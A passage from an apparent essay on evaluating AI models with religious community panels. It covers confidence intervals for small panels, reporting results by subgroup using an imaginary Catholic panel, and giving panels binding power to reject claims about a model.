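If eight out of ten randomly sampled members approve of a model, the 95% confidence interval for approval in the whole group runs from about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a panel of ten would contain eight or more supporters only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, the panel would contain eight or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result is compatible with both near-universal approval and rejection by a small majority.

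| Panel's verdict | 95% interval for the whole group |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 approve | 48% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 approve | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 approve | 69% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 approve | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 approve | 71% to 87% |

The Sri Lankan project's panel of five is in the first row. These intervals account only for random variation in who is sampled. If the developer recruited ten friends of a friend, the true uncertainty is larger, and no formula can calculate it. Small panels are still very useful for finding faults, since one member can notice that a prayer has the wrong words.

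A larger panel creates the opposite temptation, to report a precise average that hides a real division among its members. Suppose 100 Catholics read a model's answer to the married couple who asked about the pill. The answer states the Church's teaching and suggests talking to a priest. The panel members say whether it describes the teaching accurately and whether it represents their own views.

| Imaginary panel | Accurate about the teaching | Speaks for me |
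|---|---|---|
| 20 priests | 19 (95%) | 17 (85%) |
| 40 laypeople who attend weekly | 36 (90%) | 22 (55%) |
| 40 other laypeople | 34 (85%) | 9 (23%) |
| All 100 | 89 (89%) | 48 (48%) |

The 48% in the bottom row isn't representative of any of the three groups. It also depends on the developer's decision to make priests a fifth of the panel, when they are a tiny fraction of Catholics. Asking only whether the answer was "good" would have made the results even harder to interpret, because it would have mixed the members' knowledge of the teaching with their opinion of it.

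A developer should publish the results for each subgroup and each question, with the number of people and the confidence interval. It also helps to report how often members agree with one another. If two randomly chosen members give the same verdict on 70% of answers, a model that matches a random member's verdict 68% of the time does about as well as another member would. The same 68% would be a poor result if members agreed with each other 95% of the time.

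The evaluation should also record why members disagree, because the right response depends on the reason. If they disagree about the date of a fast, someone can look it up. If they disagree because customs differ by region, each may be right, and the model should ask where the user lives. If they disagree about what their religion ought to teach, as the Pakistani participants did about what a picture ought to show, the developer can report both positions or stop claiming that the model represents everyone, but can't settle the disagreement by majority vote.

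### The power to reject the model

Members may judge a model carefully and still have no influence over it. Qadri and colleagues leave to future work the question of how such evaluations should shape the development of image generators, so their participants could not stop a model that misrepresented them. Rakowski and colleagues call research extractive when local people supply the information but only the researchers' aims determine how it is interpreted and used. If a panel can only comment, the developer can also truthfully advertise the model as "developed in consultation with the community" even if the community hated the result.

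Some groups already have more power than this. Sikhism's governing body has something close to a veto, and KhalsaGPT's makers cited its authority when they stopped work. But that power belongs to the institution, and individual Sikhs who found the chatbot useful had no say.

A developer can give a panel more limited power by agreeing in writing, before the evaluation, what it will do if the model does badly. The agreement might require the developer to remove from its claim any named subgroup in which more than half the members reject the model. It should also let the panel publish its objections without the developer's approval, pay members regardless of their verdict, and require a new evaluation when the model changes. In the imaginary Catholic panel, 31 of the 40 laypeople who attend less often said that the answer did not speak for them. Under such an agreement, the developer could still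 advertise the model as giving an accurate account of Church teaching, but not as speaking for Catholics.
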